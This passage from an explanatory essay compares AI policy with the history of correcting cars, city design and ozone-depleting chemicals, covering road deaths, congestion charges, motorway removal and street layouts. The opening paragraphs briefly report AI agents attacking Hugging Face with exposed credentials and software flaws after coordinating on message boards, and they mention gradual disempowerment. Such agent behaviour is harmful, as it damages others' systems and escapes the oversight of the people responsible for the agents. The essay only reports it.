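It places AI among "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers so many things that a rule can easily restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. Some harms from AI are still familiar. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed login credentials and software flaws, which security engineers have dealt with for decades. Gradual disempowerment is much harder to foresee because it would depend on how companies and governments behave once they no longer need people.

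### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of their effects. Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious risks.

Collingridge's dilemma depends on control becoming harder over time, but the evidence dilemma does not. Even if control stays easy, waiting can be dangerous because people may suffer in the meantime.

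Bengio and colleagues add that ineffective policies can become entrenched too, so Collingridge's remedy applies to laws as well as machines. One way to follow it is to give a law an expiry date, but this does little good if renewing the law is easier than rewriting it. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 had an expiry date. By 1908 the government accepted that the act needed many amendments, but it had no time for a new law, so it proposed to renew the old one again. Parliament didn't replace it until 1930.

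AI developers also have some evidence before policymakers can see it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message boards weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Governments could act early without restricting a technology that nobody understands yet. They could start by requiring companies to report what they already know, which would be useful even if the risks turned out to be small.

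Societies may have less time to correct AI than they had with cars. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. But the number of users is a poor measure of entrenchment, because some users could stop much more easily than others. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could stop tomorrow, but a bank that uses AI to check loan applications, and has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it, would first have to hire or train replacements.

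## How countries reduced road deaths

Americans already owned 94 million motor vehicles in 1966, when Congress first gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for all new cars. Deaths per mile fell by about four-fifths over the next 48 years, although Collingridge's dilemma suggests that 1966 was far too late for an easy correction. People knew from the start that cars killed people, but they took much longer to agree on what to blame, and for a few decades the usual explanation arguably got worse.

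### From joyriders to jaywalkers

In American cities around 1920, children played in the street and adults crossed it wherever they liked. In *Street Rivals* (2007), Norton estimates that traffic accidents killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, at least three times as many as in the 1910s. About three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

At first most people blamed the drivers. Juries usually sided with pedestrians, and so did most newspapers. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a New York judge who said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw.

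People who blamed drivers for road deaths wanted to slow them down, but the police could hardly enforce the low speed limits of the time. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions in 1923 for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Local motoring interests paid for a big campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

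The petition alarmed car makers and dealers well beyond Cincinnati, and they set out to change whom people blamed. They used the insult "jaywalker", from "jay", a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in town. During city safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed warning cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. At a New York parade around 1924, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into him. Los Angeles introduced fines for jaywalking in 1925, although its police preferred to blow a whistle and let bystanders laugh at the offender. Other cities copied its rules.

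The industry also influenced the statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then sent back its own conclusions about who was at fault. Before the first forms came back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, was saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a fashion for blaming 70 to 90% of accidents on jaywalking, and he suspected that the industry was behind it.

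Norton has strong evidence of what the industry intended, but the effect of its campaign is harder to determine. Fast cars would have frightened people off the streets anyway, and many voters in Cincinnati may have wanted to drive faster than 25 miles an hour. Still, the episode shows that attribution can start out roughly right and then go wrong, especially when the companies that would have to pay for a remedy also compile the figures.

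UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises Norton's later work, describes the 1920s to the 1960s as an era of engineering, education and enforcement. Officials tried to improve roads and drivers and to keep pedestrians out of the way. The death rate fell from 16.98 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to 5.30 in 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), so it would be unfair to call this approach a complete failure. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), Norton warns against assuming that Americans of the 1920s tolerated the deaths just because they didn't respond as later generations would have.

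But people were driving so much more that annual deaths more than doubled over those 40 years, from 20,771 to 47,089. Officials also paid little attention to whether cars could be made safer in a crash.

### Injury as a design problem

Hugh De Haven, an Allied pilot in the First World War, survived a serious crash and wondered why other people died in much milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. It suggested that a person's chances depend largely on how the body comes to a stop, and that engineers could therefore prevent many deaths even if they couldn't prevent the crash.

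A little physics shows why. The average deceleration of a body that stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* is

*v*² ÷ 2*d*

A head moving at 30 miles an hour (about 13.4 metres per second) that hits a hard surface and stops within 5 centimetres decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a seat belt and a crumpling car stop it over 50 centimetres instead, it decelerates at about 18 times the acceleration of gravity, even though the driver made the same mistake.

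William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal road safety agency, built on this work. *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, which he wrote soon after the 1966 act, divides an accident into three phases. Before the crash, drink and bad brakes matter. During it, much depends on whether the doors stay shut and what people's bodies hit. Afterwards, a survivor may die because nobody in the ambulance knows first aid. Each phase offers a separate chance to save someone, so deaths can fall even if some drivers still behave badly.

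Haddon calculated that at least one car in five would injure somebody inside it before it was scrapped, countering the argument some people had made that crashes were too rare to design for. He compared the usual steering shaft to "a spear aimed at the driver's chest". Preliminary research suggested that a steering column which collapsed on impact cut drivers' deaths and injuries by 70 to 80%. That estimate came very early, and Haddon was promoting the rules that required such columns, so it deserves some caution.

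Manufacturers knew how to build safer cars well before the law required them. According to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, Ford advertised a car with many safety features in 1956. The car sold badly, and the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

### The law of 1966

Senator Abraham Ribicoff began hearings on road safety in March 1965. That November, the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style before safety and attacked General Motors' Corvair for tending to slide out of control and roll over. Nader told the Senate that people would always make mistakes, so they needed a "second line of defense", a car that protected them in a crash.

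General Motors hired private investigators to find information that would discredit Nader. They questioned his friends and relatives, and two men followed him into a Senate office building. The company's president apologised at a televised hearing in March 1966, and Nader's book became a bestseller. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0. President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966, along with a law on state road safety programmes. After several reorganisations, the new safety agency became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970.

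The dates in Weingroff's account suggest that General Motors' misconduct wasn't the only reason the country got its law. Johnson sent Congress his proposals on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation, and the hearings had started eight months before Nader's book appeared. The scandal probably made the law stronger, as the Senate committee's chief counsel expected at the time. Even so, 24 years passed between De Haven's study and the act, which suggests that good evidence wasn't enough by itself.

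### Fewer deaths per mile

The table shows what happened next. All figures are from the Federal Highway Administration except the 2025 estimate, which is from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1982 | 43,945 | 2.76 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
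| 2005 | 43,510 | 1.46 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

From 1966 to 2024 the rate fell by 78%, but the number of deaths fell by only 23%, because Americans drove more than three and a half times as far. At the 1966 rate, the traffic of 2024 would have killed about 181,000 people. (Since 1976 the official count has included only people who die within 30 days of a crash, which makes the fall look slightly larger than it was.)

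Deaths kept rising for six years after the act. The standards applied only to new cars, so millions of older ones stayed on the road, and most Americans didn't wear their seat belts until states began to require it in 1984. The sharpest change of the 1970s came in 1974 and had little to do with car design. After an oil crisis and a new national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, deaths fell by 16% that year, although people drove only 2.5% less.

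Progress has since stalled. The death rate rose during the pandemic and then fell for years, but the estimated rate for 2025 is still slightly higher than the rate for 2014. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports NHTSA's latest national estimate of 16,750 deaths in the first six months of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles, down from 17,175 deaths in the same period of 2025.

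### The Netherlands and Sweden

Deaths per mile can make a country where people have to drive a lot look safer than it is. If everyone drives twice as far and each mile becomes half as dangerous, just as many people die. Deaths per person is therefore the better measure for comparing people's chance of being killed on the road in different countries.

In 1972, when Dutch road deaths peaked at about 3,260, the Netherlands and the United States had similar rates, roughly 25 deaths per 100,000 people. By 2024 the Dutch total had fallen to about 675, or fewer than 4 per 100,000, compared with about 11.5 per 100,000 in the United States.

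Dutch parents helped change the country's priorities. More than 400 children died on Dutch roads in 1971. The next year a journalist whose daughter had been killed by a driver wrote an article titled "Stop de Kindermoord" ("Stop the child murder"), and a protest movement took the name. Its members closed streets to cars so children could play there. By calling the deaths murder, the movement blamed drivers, as most Americans had in 1920. In 1976 the government gave legal status to the *woonerf*, a residential street where cars must go at walking pace and pedestrians may use the whole width.

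In the 1990s the Dutch turned such ideas into a national policy called Sustainable Safety. Engineers give each road one main purpose. Fast traffic goes on roads without cyclists or crossings, and where cars and people have to mix, the layout forces drivers to slow down. In 30 km/h zones, humps and narrow entrances physically limit speed, as Cincinnati's mechanical governors would have done.

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, which aims to eventually end deaths and serious injuries in traffic. The policy makes the people who design and run the roads responsible for keeping the force of a crash within what a body can survive. For example, engineers put wire barriers down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on collisions. Sweden's road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to a little over 200 in 2024, while American road deaths fell by only about 7%.

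The Swedish and Dutch records are somewhat weaker evidence for Vision Zero than they appear. Around 1,300 people a year died on Swedish roads in the late 1960s, and deaths had already more than halved before parliament adopted the policy. Sweden also missed its first target, which was to halve deaths again by 2007. The Dutch total was lower in 2014, at about 570, than in 2024. Still, most households in both countries have a car, which shows that widespread car ownership doesn't have to lead to the American level of deaths.

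### Whether drivers cancelled out the benefit

The American road death rate had been falling for decades before the 1966 act. It fell by an average of 3.9% a year from 1921 to 1961 and 3.3% a year from 1966 to 2014, so the long-term trend alone doesn't show whether the act reduced deaths.

The economist Sam Peltzman made a more careful version of this argument in 1975. He used data from before the regulations to estimate how the death rate depended on factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then predicted what the rate would have been without the new rules, compared this with the actual rate, and found no benefit. According to the abstract of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the evidence is "broadly consistent" with drivers taking more risks.

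Peltzman's explanation was that safer cars make risky driving less dangerous for the driver, so drivers take more risks. The number of deaths is the number of crashes multiplied by the chance of dying in each. If belts and better steering columns cut that chance by 20%, a 25% rise in crashes cancels the gain, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The extra crashes also endanger people outside cars, who have no belts. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) reports that Peltzman found extra deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them.

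*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a much earlier argument that better brakes don't in themselves make driving safer, because drivers soon learn how quickly they can stop and leave less room. That is plausible for brakes, which drivers use every day, but it seems less likely for a stronger door latch, which they may not know they have.

Racing drivers know how well their cars will protect them. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers earn their living by driving fast, so ordinary drivers have much less to gain from using added safety to go faster.

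Studies of ordinary drivers have mostly found a smaller effect than Peltzman did, or none:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data. He found little or no offsetting and an important reduction in deaths.
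- Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile safety regulation*, also estimated how much drivers offset the rules, but their estimates were imprecise.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found at least some offsetting, but that these tests relied on aggregate data. Researchers can't tell from national totals whether the drivers who got safer cars were the ones who started driving faster, and much else changed in the same years. It is probably true that drivers offset part of the benefit by taking more risks, and that the amount varies with the device. Peltzman wouldn't dispute that some offsetting occurs. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" but points out that his critics accept the theory and argue only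 about the size of the effect.

Safer cars explain part of the decline. Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology saved 27,621 lives in 2012, when 33,782 people died. By his estimate, about 61,400 people would have died without it, or 2.07 per 100 million miles. The actual rate was 1.14, so the technology cut the 2012 rate by about 45%. The rate in 1960 was 5.06, so everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving and better medical care, must account for the drop from 5.06 to 2.07, or about 59%.

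Even the 45% isn't entirely due to engineers. Seat belts account for more than half of the lives Kahane estimates were saved since 1960, and a belt works only if someone wears it. He also estimated how many people would have died if the same crashes had happened in older cars, so his figure would leave out any extra crashes that safer cars encouraged. Medicine's share is especially hard to measure. Haddon thought that poor emergency care caused tens of thousands of American deaths a year in the 1960s, but he admitted that nobody knew.

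### Pedestrians after 2009

The rules of the 1960s mainly protected people inside cars. American pedestrian deaths rose by more than 80% between 2009 and 2022, from about 4,100 to about 7,500, while other road deaths rose by only about 18%. Pedestrian deaths had fallen to about 7,100 by 2024.

Nobody has fully explained the rise, most of which happened after dark. Bigger vehicles are probably part of the reason. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Haddon ran after he left government, found in 2023 that vehicles with tall front ends were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than those with low, sloping ones. Haddon had raised the problem in the 1960s, when he asked his readers to look at the front of a passing car and consider what shape they would choose if they knew it was going to hit them.

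Buyers don't usually choose a car based on the danger it poses to people outside it, so they put less pressure on manufacturers to reduce that danger than to protect occupants. Regulators have also been slow. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports that NHTSA has given manufacturers two more years to meet a standard for automatic emergency braking, which the agency expects to prevent 362 deaths. Cyclist deaths rose by 4% in 2025, to 1,148, even as total deaths fell.

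### What a late correction could still save

About 850,000 people died on American roads from 1943 to 1966, between De Haven's study and the 1966 act. Nobody knows how many of them collapsing steering columns or seat belts would have saved. If it was only a tenth, about 85,000 people died because of the delay.

The death rate, however, remained correctable throughout. One year's crashes didn't make the next year's harder to prevent. Deaths were easy to count, even when people disagreed about the cause. Cars also wear out, so once Congress had changed the rules for new cars, owners gradually replaced dangerous cars with safer ones. Manufacturers resisted but could not stop Congress from legislating. A country could therefore start 20 years late and still get most of the benefit from then on, although it could not undo the deaths that occurred in the meantime.

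## Which parts of car-centred city design could be undone

People replace a country's cars more steadily than they rebuild its cities, and some parts of a car-centred city are easier to undo than others. A government can change the price of driving overnight and turn a row of parking spaces into a cycle lane in a week, but a motorway can stand for decades, and a suburb's street layout may outlast everyone who lives there.

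### Charging drivers

Driving into a crowded city centre usually costs no more at rush hour than at midnight, although each extra car at rush hour slows the others. A congestion charge makes drivers pay for the delay they cause. In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2), depending on the hour, each time they drove into or out of the inner city on a weekday.

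Stockholm tested its congestion charge for seven months, with little public support. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised not to introduce road tolls. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded the trial in return. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% were positive.

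Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and drivers spent 30 to 50% less time in queues. When the trial ended on 31 July, most of the lost traffic came back at once. The charge returned in August 2007, and traffic fell again to about the same level as during the trial. Since traffic changed each time the charge started or stopped, the charge was almost certainly the cause.

Many drivers didn't notice that they were driving less. Their survey answers implied that private car trips had fallen by 5 to 10%, but the actual drop was about 30%. About two-thirds of the drivers who crossed the boundary on a given day crossed it on three or fewer days a week, which meant many of them could drop a trip without changing their routine.

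Public support for the charge fell from 43% in spring 2004 to 34% just before the trial. But in a referendum in September 2006, 53% voted to keep it, and by late 2013 support had reached 72%. Even among car owners who often paid, support rose from a low of 15% to 53%. Eliasson thinks people found the benefits larger and the nuisance smaller than they expected. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because support fell and rose in the same way among people without a car. He suspects that a later decision to spend the money on a new bypass also helped, since it showed drivers that the charge wasn't an attack on them.

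Eliasson helped to design the charge, so he isn't neutral, but the traffic counts are hard to dispute. The referendum result is less clear, because some suburbs held their own votes, and a majority of all votes cast were against the charge. However, only suburbs where polls already showed opposition held votes. *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, a later working paper, reports that support fell slightly after politicians revised the system.

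State legislators approved New York's charge in 2019, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused it just before its planned launch in June 2024. She then cut the main toll from $15 to $9, and drivers began paying it on 5 January 2025 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street. Six weeks later the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew federal approval.

The toll has reduced traffic, but its effect on speed is less certain. Our Town Downtown's *Congestion Pricing Stays* gives the transit authority's figures for most of 2025. The number of vehicles entering the zone fell by 11%, the distance driven there fell by 7.1%, and traffic moved 4.6% faster. Associated Press' *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026) gives a much higher figure from the same authority, 23% faster commutes for drivers who pay the toll. The two speed figures presumably cover different journeys.

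SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) found that even fewer vehicles were entering the zone than in the first year, but that speeds had fallen on the city's taxi-based indicator and risen in the state's before-and-after figures. A study using Google Maps estimated that traffic was faster than it would have been without the toll. This comparison is more useful because other things also affect traffic from year to year.

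The toll raised about $500 million in 2025 (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). It has survived in court so far. In March 2026, federal judge Lewis Liman ruled that Duffy's attempt to end it was "arbitrary and capricious". In July, an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' claims that the toll was discriminatory and restricted the right to travel.

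But Liman did not permanently bar the government from trying another route, as Land Line's *Court shuts down Trump's bid to end NYC congestion pricing* (2026) notes. *Sean Duffy's DOT Pitches Congestion Pricing Grants* (Colon, 2026) reports that in November the transport department was still trying to end New York's toll while offering grants for congestion pricing. Prices are easy to change, so a city can make this kind of correction in a day but may lose it just as quickly.

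### Giving street space to other uses

On 19 September 1977, drivers in the Dutch city of Groningen could no longer cut through the centre, because the council had divided it into four sectors overnight. Cyclists, pedestrians and buses could pass between the sectors. Drivers could still enter each one, but had to go back to the ring road to reach another. A trip to a shop 300 metres away in the next sector was still 300 metres by bicycle, but might now be three kilometres by car.

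Car traffic there reportedly fell by more than 40%. Many shopkeepers protested, and the council could have removed the signs and barriers as quickly as it had put them up. It made some changes but kept the sectors, which still exist almost 50 years later. By some counts, people now make about 60% of trips in the city by bicycle. The plan is only part of the reason, because Groningen is compact, has many students and already had many cyclists.

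Paris has moved in the same direction. In a March 2025 city referendum, 66% of voters supported closing another 500 streets to cars, which would remove about 10,000 parking spaces. Only about 4% of the electorate took part, so a later council that wanted the parking back could reasonably doubt how much support the closures had.

### Why new roads fill up

Many cities tried to reduce congestion by building more roads instead of restricting cars. This seldom works for long, because when a new road makes driving quicker, people drive more, until the road is about as slow as the old ones were. Economists call this induced demand.

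Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured the effect in American cities. They estimated that a 10% increase in interstate highways (the national motorway network) led to about 10% more driving on them.

Suppose people drive 15 million kilometres a day on a city's 1,000 kilometres of motorway lane, so each kilometre of lane carries 15,000 vehicles a day. If the city added 100 kilometres of lane and people drove no more than before, each kilometre would carry about 13,600 vehicles and traffic would flow better. But with an elasticity of 1, driving also rises by 10%, to 16.5 million kilometres a day, and each kilometre carries 15,000 vehicles again.

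Governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so the traffic might have caused the roads. Duranton and Turner tested this using old maps, including a 1947 plan of the interstate network and railway routes from 1898, and their result held. These maps help predict where the motorways went but are unlikely to reflect recent growth in traffic. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial vehicles and people moving to the city, and little of it came from other roads. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* lists later studies with similar results for the United States, Japan and Europe.

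The evidence shows that expanding urban roads is a poor way to reduce congestion, but City Observatory goes too far in calling it "futile". The added road space allows extra trips, which are worth something to the people who make them even if everyone still sits in traffic.

Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduces driving. If some drivers switch to a new train, others can take their place on the road. A congestion charge avoids this problem because newcomers have to pay it too. But Stockholm decided to spend the revenue from its charge on a bypass, which may bring back some of the driving that the charge prevented.

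### Motorways through neighbourhoods

In 1956 Congress approved a 41,000-mile national motorway network and agreed to pay 90% of the cost, so states had little reason to ask whether a city needed a motorway. Planners often chose routes through poor and Black neighbourhoods, where land was cheap and residents had little political power.

The US Department of Transportation estimates that building these roads displaced more than 475,000 households, or over a million people, between 1957 and 1977. The estimate leaves out people who kept their homes but lost their neighbours, and shopkeepers who lost their customers. Congress didn't create uniform rules for compensating and rehousing displaced people until 1970.

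Residents of many cities organised to stop motorway construction, in what became known as the freeway revolts. In 1959 San Francisco's governing board cancelled seven of the ten motorways planned for the city. In Boston, Governor Francis Sargent halted most new motorways in 1970 and later cancelled the Southwest Expressway, but the state had already demolished hundreds of homes for it. The cleared land eventually became a railway line and a park, which were much better for the area than a motorway, but the people who had lived there had already left.

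The revolts mostly prevented damage rather than reversing it. Removing a motorway that drivers already used was politically much harder, and San Francisco removed one only after an earthquake.

The Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decker road that cut the city off from its waterfront, opened in 1959. It was meant to reach the Golden Gate Bridge, but the revolt left it unfinished. In 1986 voters rejected a plan to demolish it, partly because they feared worse traffic. Three years later the Loma Prieta earthquake damaged it so badly that the city had to close it. People could then see how the city managed without it, and in 1990 the board voted 6–5 to take it down. Chinatown's merchants fought the decision because the road had brought them customers, and their anger contributed to the mayor's defeat in 1991.

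The motorway had carried roughly 60,000 vehicles a day. Traffic was bad at first, though the earthquake had also closed the Bay Bridge for a month. Drivers then moved to other streets or took the train, and the boulevard that replaced the motorway carried fewer than half as many vehicles.

Structural decay and a mayoral election led Seoul to uncover the Cheonggyecheon, a stream through its centre. The city had covered the stream with a road and then built an elevated motorway on top. By 2000 engineers had found serious deterioration that would be expensive to repair. Lee Myung-bak promised to remove the motorway and uncover the stream, and voters elected him mayor in 2002. Demolition began in July 2003, and a 5.8-kilometre stream with paths along its banks opened in October 2005.

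The two roads had carried about 168,000 vehicles a day, but average speeds in central Seoul changed little after the city removed them, and more people used public transport. The city also reorganised its buses and gave them more dedicated lanes in 2004, so the removal alone doesn't explain the result. But the result is what we would expect if Duranton and Turner's finding also works in reverse and people drive less when there is less road.

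Cities tend to remove the motorways they can most easily do without, so these two cases don't show that cities could safely remove every motorway. The Embarcadero Freeway, for example, never reached its intended destination. In both cases, keeping the road would also have meant paying for major repairs. Motorways may therefore be easiest to remove when they wear out, because keeping them then becomes expensive. This gives cities another chance every few decades to correct the original decision.

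### Streets that outlast their buildings

Unlike a motorway, which has one owner, a street layout serves thousands of privately owned plots. *A century of sprawl in the United States* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2015) measures how well street layouts connect by counting the roads that meet at each junction or dead end. A dead end counts as one, a T-junction as three and a crossroads as four, so a large, perfect grid averages close to four.

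Suppose a suburb has one main road with six T-junctions, each leading to a cul-de-sac. The average is

(6 × 3 + 6 × 1) ÷ 12 = 2

Two families whose back gardens touch might have to travel a kilometre to reach each other's front doors. A low average therefore encourages people to drive. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball also measured the shares of dead ends and crossroads. They dated each street using tax records for nearby buildings.

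New American streets became less connected from the 1920s, well before most people travelled by car, and federal officials were recommending cul-de-sacs by 1936. The average connectivity of new streets reached its lowest point, about 2.60, in 1994 and recovered to about 2.83 by 2012. But the network as a whole kept getting less connected for most of those 18 years, because new streets were still less connected than the average existing street.

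Old street layouts hardly ever change, which makes them a physical form of lock-in. Londoners rebuilt on almost the same street plan after the fire of 1666, as San Franciscans did after the earthquake and fire of 1906. Extending a suburban cul-de-sac would mean buying and demolishing houses, and the neighbours would probably object to the through traffic. The existing layout also influences what developers build next door, because a walkable neighbourhood is less attractive if there is nowhere to walk to.

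Policy may help make new streets better connected. Among the counties studied, connectivity improved most around Austin, Texas, where the city had promoted connected streets. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball call this evidence only suggestive, since some other places with similar policies improved much less.

Reid Ewing, a planning researcher at the University of Utah, objected that street connections are only one part of sprawl. Associated Press (2015) describes Ewing's own measure, which includes density, land use and how jobs and people cluster. By that measure, sprawl got slightly worse between 2000 and 2010. Both findings can be true, because a developer can build a well-connected grid of large houses far from any shop.

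The American recovery has not happened in much of the world. *Global trends toward urban street-network sprawl* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2020) extended the work to other countries, using an index that combines several measures of disconnection. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of the study (2020), new streets in large parts of the world are increasingly disconnected and gated communities are spreading. Southeast Asia now has some of the most sprawling cities. These places are growing quickly, so they are now making choices that later generations will find hard to change.

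Cities can partly fix disconnected streets by linking them with paths for pedestrians and cyclists. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2025) note that such paths are crucial to how well streets connect in places such as Denmark. A path between two cul-de-sacs may need only a strip of land, and it doesn't bring cars past anyone's house.

### Whether people wanted the suburbs anyway

The survival of car-based suburbs doesn't prove that they were a mistake. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of Americans said they would rather live where houses are larger and farther apart, even if schools, shops and restaurants are several miles away. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball acknowledge that many urban economists have historically seen sprawl as a desirable market outcome. A family in a cul-de-sac gets a garden and a quiet street, and may not want to give up either.

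But the market is an imperfect measure of how much people want sprawl. Drivers seldom pay for the congestion and pollution they cause, so builders supply more of it than people would choose if they paid the full cost. In many American cities, planning rules have also allowed only detached houses on most residential land, leaving buyers with few alternatives. Stockholm's experience also suggests that people are poor judges of changes they haven't tried, although suburban residents already know what suburbs are like.

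Even if cul-de-sacs suit their first residents perfectly well, the case against them is that they leave later residents with less choice. According to McGill University's account of the 2015 study, the grid in central Los Angeles allows people to build more densely later, whereas neighbourhoods with many cul-de-sacs will be almost impossible to densify. A grid can hold detached houses for as long as people want them, and flats can replace them if preferences change.

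### What cities never got back

In November 2026, New York State began removing the stretch of I-81 that runs through Syracuse. Its construction in the 1960s had helped destroy the 15th Ward, a largely Black neighbourhood. The state can return the land to the city but can't restore the neighbourhood, because the residents scattered long ago and many of the shops and churches they shared closed. Someone displaced at 30 in 1960 would be 96 in 2026. Land also tends to become more valuable once a motorway has gone, so the displaced families' descendants may not be able to afford to live there.

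Seoul's restoration of the Cheonggyecheon is incomplete in a different way. The old stream no longer has enough water of its own, so the city pumps more in, mostly from the Han River. Visitors may not mind, since they get a pleasant place to walk, but many traders who had worked along the old road had to leave.

| What people tried to change | Example | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
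| Price of driving | Stockholm | Just over 3 years from political deal to first charge | 1.9 billion kronor, including the first year's operation | Reversed about a fifth of traffic across the boundary |
| Use of streets | Groningen | Overnight, after years of argument | Low, mostly signs and barriers | Reversed most through traffic |
| Planned motorways | San Francisco, 1959 | One vote | Low before construction starts | Stopped, so there was little to reverse |
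| Existing motorways | Embarcadero Freeway | About 11 years from earthquake to finished boulevard | Tens of millions of dollars | Reversed |
| Existing motorways | Cheonggyecheon | 27 months from demolition to opening | About 386 billion won | Road removed, stream partly restored |
| Layout of new streets | United States | 18 years to recover from 2.60 to 2.83 | Probably low if planned from the start | Partly corrected |
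| Layout of old streets | American suburbs | Generations, if ever | Buying and demolishing homes | Mostly unchanged |
| Dispersed neighbourhoods | 475,000 American households | No known way back | Money can compensate people but not restore the community | Never restored |

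## How the ozone layer and leaded petrol were dealt with

In the twentieth century, damage to the ozone layer and lead pollution built up unseen, unlike the motorway that Syracuse residents could watch being built through their neighbourhood. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, thinned the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Lead from petrol settled in soil and in people's bones, and damaged children's brains. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to introduce both CFCs and leaded petrol.

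Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after two chemists first warned about them. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but drivers in one country could still buy it in 2021.

### From a theory to a hole

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the danger of CFCs in 1974. CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen. It also means that nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift about for decades and eventually rise into the stratosphere, where most of the ozone is. Ultraviolet light then splits them and releases chlorine, which attacks ozone in two steps:

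Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then passes it to a loose oxygen atom. This turns the ozone into ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine able to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up.

The prediction that CFCs would damage the ozone layer came from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss caused by them. The United States still banned them from most spray cans in 1978. Their use in refrigerators, foams and solvents kept growing, while the estimated danger fell. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer. It lowered the figure to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

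In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest value over Antarctica fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. A NASA satellite had also recorded the drop, but its software flagged such low readings as probable errors, and the British team published first.

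Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemical, but nobody had predicted the hole. Existing models left out the clouds that form in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere. NOAA (2026), the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that chlorine interacts with particles in these clouds in a way that lets it destroy ozone, and that a ring of wind called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place.

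### Why countries could agree

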